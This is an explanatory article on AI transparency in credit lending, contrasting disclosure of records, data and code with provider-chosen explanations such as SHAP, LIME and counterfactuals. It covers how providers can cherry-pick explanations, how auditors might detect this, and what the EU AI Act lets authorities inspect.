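# Disclosure for checking AI compliance and explanations chosen by the provider

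## Who decides what is shown about an AI system

Disclosure, in AI regulation, means releasing source material about an AI system (records, data, program code, or access to the model itself) to someone who can examine it independently. A provider-chosen explanation is an account of a system, or of one of its decisions, whose content and method the provider selects. The provider is the company or body that develops the system and supplies it under its own name. Laws and company policies call both disclosure and provider-chosen explanations "transparency", but someone who receives only an explanation has to trust the provider on points that a person with the source material could check.

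The difference matters most to an overseer, meaning a public authority or court with legal power to check compliance. Some breaches of the law, such as discrimination in lending, appear only across thousands of decisions.

### A refused loan

Suppose a bank refuses someone a loan after scoring the application with an AI model bought from a provider. The bank is a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. The provider also sold the bank a tool that picks out reasons for each refusal. The bank's letter to the applicant, who is the affected person, gives two of these reasons: "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" and "length of employment". Both phrases come from the sample form attached to the US credit rules. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) reproduces part of that form.

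US law requires lenders to send letters of this kind. *Comment for 1002.9*, from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer lending, sets out the details. The lender must give its principal reasons, and these must accurately describe factors it considered or scored. The CFPB says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and it has some freedom in choosing which factors to name. It may pick those on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or for all applicants, or use another method that gives substantially similar results. In the EU, according to the European Parliament's summary of the consumer credit directive, consumers can ask for human intervention when a lender assesses their creditworthiness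 automatically.

If the applicant suspects that the model marks down people of a certain ethnic group, the letter won't help them check. Short employment may have been a principal reason even if the model treats the group worse overall. To find out, someone would need the bank's records of many applications, with the inputs, score and outcome of each, and some way of telling which applicants belong to the group. They could then compare people with similar finances. The training data and the list of variables would let them look for inputs that stand in for ethnicity. If they also had query access, meaning they could run their own applications through the model, they could submit pairs that differ in one detail and see whether the score changes.

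In November 2019 an Apple Card customer complained on Twitter that Goldman Sachs, the bank behind the card, had given him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, and that a customer service agent could not explain why. The law requires lenders to give reasons only when they deny credit, so customers like him had no right to any. The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated. According to its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), the department's analysts took underwriting data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants and ran a regression, a statistical technique that can compare outcomes for people whose other characteristics are alike. They found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. The department found no unlawful discrimination, although the bank's explanations to customers had been poor.

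The reverse can happen too, if the allegations against the student lender Earnest Operations are right. Earnest denies them but agreed in July 2025 to pay $2.5 million to settle. According to the settlement text, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, one of Earnest's scoring models used the average loan default rate at the applicant's college or university, which penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones. Employees who manually rejected an application chose up to three reasons from a drop-down menu. Versions of the menu lacked some of the educational variables that the models weighed, and when the real reason was missing, employees picked another. An applicant could therefore receive a letter giving a plausible but wrong reason. Even a correct letter would have covered only that applicant's weak points, without showing that the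 model penalised some groups more often than others.

### Disclosure and communication

Arguments over substituting explanations for disclosure are older than AI. Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022), in *Reclaiming transparency*, distinguish a "logic of disclosure" from a "logic of communication". Under the first, an institution releases the documents themselves, such as minutes, transcripts or datasets, and does little to shape what people see beyond granting access. Under the second, the institution describes the material without releasing it, and decides what to reveal, when, and with what slant.

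Busuioc and her co-authors use the example of the European Central Bank, which sets monetary policy for the euro area. Under pressure to become more open, the bank resisted giving access to raw information and offered a definition of transparency instead. It argued in its annual reports that transparency meant "not only releasing information, but also structuring that information" so that the public could understand it, and that central banks had to explain clearly how they interpreted their mandates. This aim is reasonable in itself, but Busuioc and her co-authors object that the bank did the structuring and so set the terms of its own scrutiny.

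A post-hoc explanation of an AI system's decision is produced afterward by a separate method, typically a second, simpler model that approximates the system. The provider can therefore answer questions about its system while keeping it closed. It also has a commercial interest in the answers and some room to choose among them, because different methods can produce different reasons for the same refusal. This does not imply that providers usually mislead. An explanation chosen by the provider may be accurate, but an outsider cannot tell whether it is.

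One drawback of raw material is that most people cannot read it. Busuioc and colleagues accept this, but reply that journalists, academics and campaign groups can read it for them and raise the alarm, as they already do with public records. This seems right for records and data, but less obviously so for a neural network with billions of parameters. An expert may have the whole model and still not understand it, though they can at least test it.

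### A scale between the two

Most documents about an AI system combine disclosure for checking compliance with explanations chosen by the provider. It helps to ask who chose the content, who can check it, and against what standard.

| Material | Who selects the content | Who can check it | Standard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal letter | The bank, with the provider's tool | A regulator with the bank's records; the applicant hardly at all | Reasons must be the actual ones |
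| Technical file | The provider, under headings fixed by law | An authority that can also examine the system | The legal requirements for the system |
| Application records | The regulator, from whatever the bank has kept | The regulator, or an auditor with the same records | Discrimination law |
| Query access | Whoever writes the queries | Anyone with the same access | Whatever rule the tester is applying |

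The EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to write a technical file before selling it. The file falls between disclosure and an explanation chosen by the provider, because the law sets some of its contents but the provider writes the text. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer, 2023) lists some of the contents required by the 2021 draft of the Act: the general logic of the system and its algorithms, the key design choices, and the main classification choices. Busuioc and colleagues, who also worked from the draft, count such files as communication, because the authority learns about the system from the provider's description. They count source code and training data, which the draft let authorities obtain, as disclosure.

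That sorting is correct about who writes the disclosures, but it understates the value of the fixed headings. A provider that must describe its key design choices cannot leave the subject out, and an authority that holds the code can catch a false description. However, the same paper predicts that short-staffed authorities will do little of this checking unless something draws their attention to a particular system.

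How far even a refusal letter can be checked depends on who is reading it. To the applicant, it is a bare assertion. The Massachusetts Attorney General's staff could compare Earnest's list of possible refusal reasons with the inputs to its models, and the mismatch became one of the allegations. The public usually depends on the overseer's account. New Yorkers received a report on the Apple Card data but not the data itself, though the regulator that wrote the report had no commercial interest in the card.

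A company also limits what can later be disclosed when it decides what to record. Until 2018 Earnest's underwriters could override the model's recommendation, and the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleges that the company had no practice for recording when or why they did so. Regulators cannot inspect records that were never made, so the settlement requires Earnest to keep the inputs, the model's prediction, how the company used that prediction, the decision, any price offered and the later repayment history for each application. Earnest must also give the Attorney General raw data on Massachusetts consumers when asked, so that the office can check compliance.

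A change in the legal standard can change what counts as a breach, even when the evidence is the same. The complaint about college default rates concerned disparate impact, in which a rule that is neutral on its face produces unequal results. In April 2026 the CFPB published amendments to the federal credit regulation so that it no longer covers this form of discrimination from 21 July 2026, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig explains in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). It is unclear whether the courts will accept the change. Under the amended regulation, a regulator could run the same regression on the same records, find the same gap between groups, and have no federal breach to report under that regulation.

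### Accountability and audit

Access to good material still does not make anyone answer for what is in it. Much of this literature uses the definition in Bovens (2007), *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, which describes accountability as a relationship between an actor, such as an agency or a company, and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or a regulator. The actor must report its conduct to the forum and justify it. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences, from a fine to bad publicity, though they can also be favourable. Some theorists do not require possible consequences and consider reporting and debate sufficient. Bovens requires them because, in his view, the possibility of sanctions distinguishes being held to account from supplying information without commitment.

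Transparency alone does not meet this definition, because a company can publish everything without any particular forum having to look at it. The applicant with the refusal letter has a little information and no power to question the bank about it. In the Apple Card case, the regulator had several thousand pages of records, interviewed witnesses, made the bank justify its decision on each person who had complained to the regulator, and checked those justifications against the bank's credit policy.

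Explanation was part of that process, as it is part of Bovens's definition. The bank's explanations were more useful because it gave them to someone who already held the records and could ask again. Questioning also depends on information, since a forum without it has nothing to ask about. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials told people who challenged the tax authority's algorithm that they could not access its inputs.

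In *AI Transparency in Trustworthy AI*, a doctoral thesis that covers the AI Act as adopted, Söderlund (2025) argues that information for individuals remains relevant, but that enforcement of EU technology law depends on what information the oversight bodies can see and whether they have the independence and resources to use it.

Auditors, who need not be overseers, do much of the checking. In an internal audit, the provider's own staff check the system, ideally people who did not build it. In an external audit, people outside the provider check it against stated criteria. Audits also differ in access level, meaning what the auditor may examine. Black-box access covers only the system's outputs, white-box access covers its internals, and outside-the-box access covers the documents, data and staff around it.

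The Earnest settlement, which concerns a company that built models for its own lending, combines internal checks with reports to the Attorney General. Earnest must set up an internal oversight team for its algorithms and test its underwriting models every year for compliance with fair lending law. It may hire an independent third party to help with a first review of its compliance, but it remains responsible either way. A company can have internal checks and not carry them out. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleges that Earnest already had a policy under which its compliance officer was to receive written certification of every new lending criterion, and that the officer never received one. External auditors can expose mismanagement and recommend improvements, but usually someone else has to enforce them, as Bovens notes of public audit offices.

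### What explanations are for

Much research goes into explanations even though they establish little about compliance. Gyevnar and colleagues trace this to what they call the transparency gap. The law treats transparency as a means to other things, such as accountability and human rights. Research on explainable AI, which develops methods for explaining what models do, tends to treat it as an end, a property that an algorithm either has or lacks. A researcher can therefore produce an intelligible explanation and consider the transparency problem solved, even if the affected person is no better able to contest the decision.

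The paper distinguishes trustworthy systems from accountable ones on similar grounds. A trustworthy system gives its user good reasons to accept an output as correct, while an accountable system allows people to assign blame properly when the output is wrong. An explanation that gives users good reasons to accept an output may not help anyone assign blame for an error.

Busuioc, Curtin and Almada think the logic of communication had already entered the draft Act. Gyevnar and his co-authors judge the draft more favourably. They think it contains a broad idea of transparency that computer scientists have read too narrowly. Both readings can be true, because the Act's purposes are broad and in several places it lets the provider choose the means. Busuioc, Curtin and Almada ask for more disclosure and fewer opaque models in public administration. Gyevnar and his co-authors would keep explanation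 tools but assess each one together with the system it explains, because a wrong explanation is arguably worse than none.

Explanations are better than raw records for some purposes. Developers rely on them to find faults in their own models, as Busuioc and colleagues readily acknowledge despite their criticism of explanations. A misleading explanation wastes some of a developer's time, but the developer has the model, so further testing exposes the problem. Explaining what drove a score can also prompt a deployer's staff to look again. A loan officer who sees that length of employment counted heavily may notice that the employment date on the form is wrong.

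The US legislators who introduced letters explaining credit refusals in the 1970s expected them to teach rejected applicants where their credit was deficient. They also meant the letters to deter discrimination. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) recounts their theory that lenders who have to state their reasons are less likely to discriminate. This deterrence presumably works best when a lender thinks someone might compare the stated reasons with the real ones.

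People who want to know what to change are probably the best served, provided the explanation is designed to tell them. Many explanations are not. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) describes "reasons without recourse", where a letter lists the features that mattered most to the model, but changing them would not get the applicant the loan. Path to Apple Card, which Goldman Sachs and Apple introduced in June 2020, was more direct. It gave some declined applicants step-by-step instructions, such as paying on time and reducing card debt. By March 2021, more than 70,000 people had enrolled and nearly 5,000 had obtained the card, according to the New York State Department of Financial Services. Applicants could benefit without seeing the model because the bank had committed to approving those who completed the steps.

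## How a provider can choose among explanations

The refused applicant's letter gave two reasons, income and length of employment, both from a tool the provider had sold to the bank. Such tools mostly produce one of two kinds of post-hoc explanation. A feature attribution gives each input a share of responsibility for the output, and the inputs with the largest shares become the reasons in the letter. A counterfactual explanation states which changes to the inputs would have changed the decision. Either kind can yield many answers for a single refusal, so someone has to decide which one the applicant will read.

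### Dividing a score among its inputs

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is among the most popular attribution methods. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, adapted it from a game theory formula that divides a team's winnings among the players according to what each one adds. SHAP treats the inputs as the players and divides the gap between the applicant's score and an average score among them.

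Write v(S) for the score one would expect from the model if one knew only the inputs in some group S. For a model with M inputs, the share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ (s! (M − s − 1)! / M!) × (v(S plus i) − v(S))

The sum covers every group S of inputs that leaves out i, and s is the number of inputs in S. The last bracket measures how much revealing input i changes the expected score. The fraction in front averages that change over all possible orders of revealing the inputs one at a time.

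When inputs interact, the share of the result assigned to each one can depend on the order in which they are considered. Suppose a model deducts 10 points only from applicants who have both a low income and a short job history, and an explanation compares such an applicant with someone who has neither. Whichever fact is considered second is assigned the whole deduction. Averaging over the two orders assigns 5 points to each fact.

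Lundberg and Lee showed that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of shares, only this formula meets three conditions. The shares must add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output. An absent input must get a share of zero. And if the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, regardless of which other inputs are present, its share must not fall.

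The theorem still seems to leave the provider choices, because it applies only after someone has decided what it means not to know an input. Most models cannot score an application with blanks in it, so SHAP fills the blanks with values from other people, who make up the reference data, and averages the results. The theorem does not determine who those people should be. The calculation also leaves some room for choice. Twenty inputs form about a million groups, so the software usually relies on sampling, or on shortcuts for particular types of model.

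Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) in *Why Should I Trust You?*. LIME makes many altered copies of one case, runs them through the model, and fits a linear formula to the outputs. Copies closer to the original count for more: each has the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. Whoever runs LIME chooses σ, the number of copies, and the number of inputs the explanation may include.

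The fitted formula describes the model only near one case and may be badly wrong elsewhere. Ribeiro and his co-authors acknowledge that if the model behaves very irregularly even near that case, a faithful linear formula may not exist. They suggest measuring how well the formula fits and showing the result to the user.

LIME exposed a flaw in a classifier that sorted online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. The explanations showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The accuracy figure did not reveal this. The people reading the explanations wanted to find faults, and they were free to try other settings or another method if LIME turned up nothing.

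### Stating what would have changed the decision

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* that people be told what would have led to a different decision. In their example, an applicant refused a loan on an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have secured it. They wanted to help people understand a decision, contest it, or do better next time, without requiring companies to reveal how their models work.

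To find a counterfactual, a program searches for an altered application x′ that makes this quantity as small as possible:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the model's score for the altered application and y′ is the score the applicant needed. The first term penalises missing that score. The second term, d, penalises moving far from the real application x. The program raises λ until f(x′) is close enough to y′.

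The result depends heavily on how d measures distance, as Wachter and her co-authors showed with their own model. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race, and asked what would bring each prediction to the overall average. One Black student with a below-average prediction had a grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28. When they measured distance as the plain sum of squared differences, the answer was a grade average of 5.3, an exam score of 28.9, and being white. When they adjusted for how widely each input varies among students, it was a grade average of 3.4, an exam score of 33.4, and being white. For the same model and student, changing the distance measure shifted the advice from raising grades to raising the exam score.

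Both answers changed the student's race, which is evidence that the prediction depended on it. But Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant, because each counterfactual describes only some of the ways a decision depends on the inputs. They doubt that explanations of individual decisions can do much to enforce fairness, and think large-scale statistical analysis is probably better for finding systematic bias.

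A correctly calculated counterfactual is a true statement about the model, and so is every other one the program could have found for the same person. A provider can therefore hide something by choosing among them, without saying anything false.

### The method and its settings

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) identifies four choices a provider can use to influence an explanation: the method, its parameters, the exact model, and the reference data.

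To show the effect of the method, they applied four attribution methods to one model's prediction of whether a person in a dataset based on the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000. SHAP gave the person's age a large share of the attribution, while a method based on DiCE, a program that generates counterfactuals, gave the largest share to capital gains. Methods can even disagree about the direction of an input's effect. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) applies four methods to a neural network's prediction that a person had diabetes. The person's body mass index counted against the diagnosis in the SHAP explanation and in favour of it in the LIME explanation.

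For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Of these, 21 had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. One described a loan refusal in which bankruptcy counted towards the denial under one method and against it under another. In a separate study, the researchers showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

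They also measured how often six methods disagree. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, a dataset that describes criminal defendants by seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for at least some defendants. Disagreement was stronger on German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants with 20 features, perhaps because more features allow more rankings. On images, however, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of about 0.9, where 1 means identical rankings.

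Bordt and his co-authors accept that the methods measure different things, so nobody should expect them to agree, and say this is their point. An engineer can pick the method that fits the question at hand, but the applicant gets a list of reasons without being told which question the method was chosen for, and would probably not know what to do with that information anyway.

A provider that has settled on one method can still choose its parameters. LIME's results vary with σ and the number of copies, and counterfactuals vary with the measure of distance. Even with fixed settings, a counterfactual program can return many answers. On German Credit, with a common type of black-box model, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. They concede that researchers have found principled ways to set some parameters, including σ, and that tests can rule out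 methods whose output barely depends on the model. But they think a growing number of plausible methods and settings remain, with no fundamental reason to prefer one.

### The exact model

A provider that trains several models on the same data will often find them about equally accurate. Researchers call such a group a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The models may reach the same decision about an applicant but produce different explanations.

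Bordt and colleagues trained a linear regression and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on a medical dataset to predict how patients' diabetes would progress. The linear regression was 71% accurate and the random forest 74%, and they agreed on 94% of their predictions. Even when both models made the same prediction for a patient, SHAP could explain it quite differently for each model.

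Counterfactuals also transferred poorly between models. On German Credit, the researchers used a gradient boosted tree, another model built from decision trees, to generate counterfactuals for a typical applicant. Fewer than half of them also worked for a logistic regression that had made the same decision and was almost as accurate. On a breast cancer dataset, the researchers found many counterfactuals that changed only one variable for a linear model, but none for a random forest. So the choice of model can determine whether a short explanation exists.

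It is less clear that this is a defect. If two models work differently, their explanations should differ, and Rawal and colleagues make this one of their principles for judging explanations. In the running example, one particular model scored the applicant, and the explanation should describe that model. But many methods test a model on artificial combinations of inputs that no real person has, so two explanations can differ because of behaviour that never affects an actual applicant. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) cautions, for a related reason, that differing attributions are not conclusive evidence of different mechanisms.

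An overseer would also find this choice hard to challenge, because the provider can defend its model as accurate without mentioning that it preferred the model's explanations.

### The reference data

The effect of reference data is easiest to see in a model simple enough to calculate by hand. Suppose a lender's score is

2 × income + 3 × years employed

with income in tens of thousands of euros. An applicant with an income of 3 and 2 years of employment scores 12. For a linear score like this one, if the calculation treats the inputs as independent, Lundberg and Lee's formula reduces to the weight of each input times the applicant's distance from the reference average.

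Suppose the provider uses people approved at the bank's city branches as reference data. They average 5 for income and 3 for years employed, which gives an average score of 19. Revealing the applicant's income first lowers the expected score from 19 to 15, and revealing it second lowers the score from 16 to 12, so income's share is −4 either way. Employment's share is 3 × (2 − 3), or −3. People approved at rural branches have a lower average income (3.5) but a higher average for years employed (4).

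| Reference data | Average income | Average years employed | Average score | Share of income | Share of employment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| City branches | 5 | 3 | 19 | −4 | −3 |
| Rural branches | 3.5 | 4 | 19 | −1 | −6 |

The applicant's main problem is income in the comparison with the city customers and, by a wide margin, length of employment in the comparison with the rural customers. In both rows the shares add up to −7, the applicant's true distance from the average score, so checking the arithmetic would not expose either choice. US credit rules leave lenders a similar choice of comparison group when they pick the principal reasons.

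Bordt and colleagues show the same effect on an invented dataset with two population groups. They calculated SHAP attributions for one member of the first group twice, once with that group as the reference and once with the whole dataset. Changing the reference moved almost all of the attribution from one feature to the other.

The reference groups in these examples differ considerably. *RelShap* (2026), which studies a variant of SHAP, reports that choosing between the training data and the full dataset makes a negligible difference as long as the two have similar distributions. Heavily skewed reference data can distort explanations substantially. A rule that tied the reference data to the training data would therefore remove much of the provider's freedom to choose a reference group, at least where the training data resemble current applicants. It would not settle whether an applicant should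 be compared with everyone or only with people in similar circumstances, and there are reasonable arguments for both.

### When interests conflict

People who develop explanation methods already know about this ambiguity, and many of them are not troubled by it. Bordt and his co-authors think this is because these people have cooperative contexts in mind, in which everyone wants the same thing. A developer looking for faults in a model can run five methods and learn from the differences in their results. A company that builds a tool for diagnosing skin cancer wants the doctors who use it to understand it. In an adversarial context, the party giving the explanation and the party receiving it have opposing interests. An applicant who suspects discrimination wants to contest the refusal, and the lender would prefer an explanation that gives no grounds for doing so.

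The paper connects this with trust. People come to trust someone's explanations by testing them repeatedly, and a person who expects further questions has a reason to be truthful. Unlike the regulator in the Apple Card case, a refused applicant usually gets one letter and no chance to ask again.

The two contexts are not fully separate, because the same lender and applicant can be in both. A lender that wants more customers and an applicant who wants to qualify share an interest in good advice, as the Path to Apple Card programme suggests, but they become opponents when the question is whether the model discriminates. Bordt and colleagues also treat the developer and the user of a system as one party, because their interests typically align. In the loan example, those interests align only in part. The bank has to answer to its regulator if the reasons are wrong, so it wants a tool that gets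 them right, but it may be less keen on one that reveals discrimination.

The paper predicts that inherently interpretable models, which are simple enough for people to read directly, would escape much of its criticism. It did not test this, and it reported no known research on such models in an adversarial setting. Krishna and colleagues provide some indirect support, since they found that explanation methods disagreed about as much over a neural network as over a logistic regression, or more. But the two-input score above is about as interpretable as a model can be, and its "main reason" still depended on the reference data. The formula itself would help the applicant there, because they could use the weights to work out the effect of any change and ignore the lender's choice of main reason.

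### Grading explanations

If Bordt and colleagues are right, a regulator can't resolve the ambiguity by asking for the correct explanation. They argue that a complicated black-box model doesn't have one, because nothing inside it corresponds to "the reason" for a decision and each explanation method highlights a different property of the model. They compare the problem to clustering, the sorting of data into groups, where several groupings can be sensible and none is the right one.

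Rawal and colleagues are more optimistic. They agree that there is no true explanation to compare against, but think one can still grade explanations. Their measure, AXE, uses only the inputs that an explanation lists as important to find people similar to the applicant. The explanation scores well if the model's decisions about these people predict its decision about the applicant.

Grading explanations matters even more because a provider can deliberately falsify them, not just choose among defensible ones. Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on three datasets with models that decided by race or gender alone. It always scored explanations that named the protected feature above the false ones, while two older measures went wrong in half of the comparisons. This is a strong result, but in real discrimination the protected feature is usually only one influence among several. AXE also needs a set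 of applications and the model's decisions on them, and a grader who has those could look for discrimination without reading any explanations.

A high accuracy score for an explanation may not mean much either, because an explanation can be perfectly faithful to a model and convey nothing beyond the prediction itself (*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, 2025). Similarly, Bordt and colleagues found that on the breast cancer data, SHAP explanations of a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to tell apart from those of the same type of classifier trained on random labels, which was right only 36% of the time.

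Applicants could try pooling their letters and checking them for consistency. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) analyses a version of this mathematically, in which an auditor or a group of users can collect decisions and their explanations. They can need an impractically large number of queries when people are described by many features, because each explanation applies only to one person and others with very similar features, so few explanations overlap enough to contradict each other. The paper concludes that users in such settings may have no way to verify that the explanations are not made up.

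Explanations can help an auditor who has reason to believe them. *XAudit* (2022) found in experiments that explanations significantly reduced the average number of queries an audit needed. It left incorrect explanations to future work, and those are the ones an auditor would worry about in a dispute.

### Choosing the ranking rule afterwards

Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, precisely define what it means for a provider to pick the explanation that suits it. Their definition starts with the models and methods considered for producing a counterfactual, and a rule for ranking the results that includes a way to break ties. The models and methods produce a set of candidates for each person. A provider cherry-picks if it reports any candidate other than the one its own rule ranks first.

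The definition takes the rule as given, whether or not it is a good one, so honest differences of opinion about explanations do not count as cherry-picking. Identifying cherry-picking therefore depends on knowing which rule the provider really used.

In one example, a 30-year-old woman in temporary work who earns €25,000 has been refused a loan. Five candidate explanations each describe changes that would have led to approval. One reasonable rule for choosing among them is sparsity, which selects the explanation that changes the fewest features. Another is proximity, which selects the one at the smallest overall distance from the applicant, after scaling the features to make them comparable.

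| Candidate | Income | Gender | Employment | Age | Features changed | Rank by sparsity | Distance | Rank by proximity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| e1 | €28,000 | Male | Temporary | 30 | 2 | 1 | 1.044 | 2 |
| e2 | €30,000 | Female | Permanent | 35 | 3 | 2 | 1.500 | 4 |
| e3 | €26,000 | Female | Permanent | 31 | 3 | 3 | 1.025 | 1 |
| e4 | €35,000 | Male | Temporary | 32 | 3 | 4 | 1.470 | 3 |
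| e5 | €30,000 | Male | Permanent | 35 | 4 | 5 | 1.803 | 5 |

Under sparsity, the lender has to report e1, which says that the applicant would have got the loan if she had earned €3,000 more and been a man. A lender that wants to avoid this can look through the candidates, choose e3, and then announce that it ranks by proximity. The applicant then reads that she needed to earn €1,000 more, have a permanent job and be a year older. This is true, and it looks like the best available answer under a standard rule, but it hides the role of gender.

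The margin between e3 and e1 is small, 1.025 against 1.044, and depends on the scaling. Hinns and colleagues scaled income and age by their ranges in the example, €10,000 and five years. If the lender had used ranges of €200,000 and 50 years, e1 would have come first under proximity as well. So a lender that has publicly committed to proximity may still be able to influence which explanation comes first by choosing the scaling.

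### What auditors could detect

Hinns and colleagues then asked whether an outside auditor could catch this, and varied how much of the explanation procedure the auditor could see.

An auditor with full access has the models, code, ranking rule and random seeds (the starting values that make a program's random choices repeatable). The experiment used the 1994 census data, a random forest, and DiCE with ten different seeds, producing up to ten candidate counterfactuals per person. The fictional provider avoided any counterfactual that changed a person's sex, relationship or marital status. When it claimed to rank by proximity, the auditor could expose the false claim by rerunning the procedure on ten people, because some of the reported explanations were not the closest available.

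When the provider claimed to rank by sparsity, the same check on the first ten people found no mismatches. Many candidates changed the same number of features, so the provider could usually find an evasive one that tied for first place. Among the first 100 people, the check found eight mismatches. At that rate, an auditor who checked ten people at random would miss the cherry-picking about 40% of the time, and one who checked 50 would miss it less than 2% of the time. Larger samples therefore partly solve the problem, but only if the provider committed to its rule before it saw the candidates.

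An auditor with partial access lacks some of this information. They may have the code but not the seeds, for example, or may not have the model. The researchers repeatedly generated counterfactuals for 500 people, changing the seeds for the model in some runs and for DiCE in others. They did this both with all features open to change and with the sensitive features held fixed, which made 100 matched pairs of runs. In 25 of the pairs, the restricted run needed fewer changes per person on average, even though it had fewer options. This can happen because DiCE's random search stops at the first counterfactual that works, and fixing some features can by chance lead it to a simpler one.

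Because of the overlap, an auditor cannot infer much from the quality of the explanations. The restricted runs did no better in the other 75 pairs, so comparing many runs might reveal a tendency. But a provider hands over the results of only one run, and the auditor has to judge them against variation that chance alone could produce.

An auditor who sees only the explanations has almost no way to detect cherry-picking. Hinns and colleagues prove that if there is no limit on the possible models, methods and rules, cherry-picking is undetectable, because some combination could have produced any given explanation honestly. They describe one exception, where the provider says that it uses a simple type of model. Its explanations may then be too complex for a model of that type. For example, a lender might claim to use a linear model, while the collected explanations imply that it approves women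 with incomes up to €50,000 and men with incomes above that. No linear model of income and gender can produce this pattern, so something in the lender's account must be wrong.

These experiments cover one dataset and one family of counterfactual programs, and DiCE's random search only loosely limits the number of changes. A provider would have less opportunity to hide noncompliance if the program always found the sparsest counterfactual. The proof for the explanations-only case does not depend on these details, and it applies to refused applicants who compare their letters.

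### Fixing the procedure in advance

Because detection works so poorly, Hinns and colleagues recommend giving the provider fewer choices. The provider should disclose the full procedure, including all parameters, seeds and the amount of computation, so that an auditor can reproduce each explanation. It should not be free to choose its seeds, so a regulator could require a set declared beforehand or an average over several seeds. For areas such as banking, Hinns and colleagues want shared standards for the ranking rule, the types of model, the counterfactual methods and the features that an explanation may change.

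The researchers stress that reproduction has a limit. If an auditor reruns the stated procedure and gets the same explanation, this shows that the procedure could have produced it. The provider may still have tried twenty other procedures first without disclosing them. It therefore matters who sets the standard and when. A provider that writes its own rule can first work out which rule looks best across all its customers, even if it then publishes that rule and follows it exactly.

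A regulator's standard would prevent such cherry-picking and make explanations from different lenders comparable. The explanations still would not be evidence about discrimination. If the standard were proximity, with the scaling in the loan example, every lender with that model would report e3 to that applicant, and she would not learn that being a man would have helped. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026), a survey of more than 300 publications, argues more generally that post-hoc methods are structurally incapable of certifying that a model applies the same reasoning to different groups. Its reason is that certification depends on what would happen if a person's group changed, which observed data cannot settle without assumptions about cause and effect.

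## What the EU AI Act lets authorities inspect

An overseer who cannot rely on a provider's explanations needs material to examine independently. The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to create and keep such material, and lets authorities demand it. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness are high-risk under the Act, so these rules cover the loan model. However, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed most of these rules until 2 December 2027.

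National market surveillance authorities do most of the checking. The EU already uses this type of body to check whether products meet safety rules. *Market Surveillance and Control of AI Systems in the Union Market* (Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou, 2025) describes enforcement on two levels, with providers monitoring their own systems after sale and authorities supervising the providers. When a bank uses a system directly in its lending, the authority is normally the one that already supervises the bank, according to the current text of the Act's main article on inspection (European Commission, *Article 74*).

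| Material | Who produces it | What the Act prescribes | What an authority could compare it with | Breach it could reveal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical documentation | Provider | A list of contents | Test data, code, the system's behaviour | Missing bias tests, false descriptions |
| Logs | The system, as the provider designed it | Purposes, but rarely contents | The bank's application records | Use of an untested version |
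| Monitoring plan and results | Provider, partly with deployers' data | Active collection of performance data | Complaints, loan outcomes | Known faults left uncorrected |
| Incident reports | Provider | Which incidents count, and deadlines | Complaints, monitoring results | Failure to report |
| Training and test data | Provider | Quality criteria | The description in the technical file | Unsuitable or misdescribed data |
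| Source code | Provider | No set form | The design described in the file | A design that differs from the file |

### The technical file

Article 11 requires the provider to keep the system's technical documentation up to date after the sale. Annex IV lists the minimum contents, which include what the system is designed to optimise, the assumptions the provider made about groups of people, where the training data came from, and how the provider labelled and cleaned it. The documentation must also give the system's accuracy for specific groups and describe foreseeable risks of discrimination.

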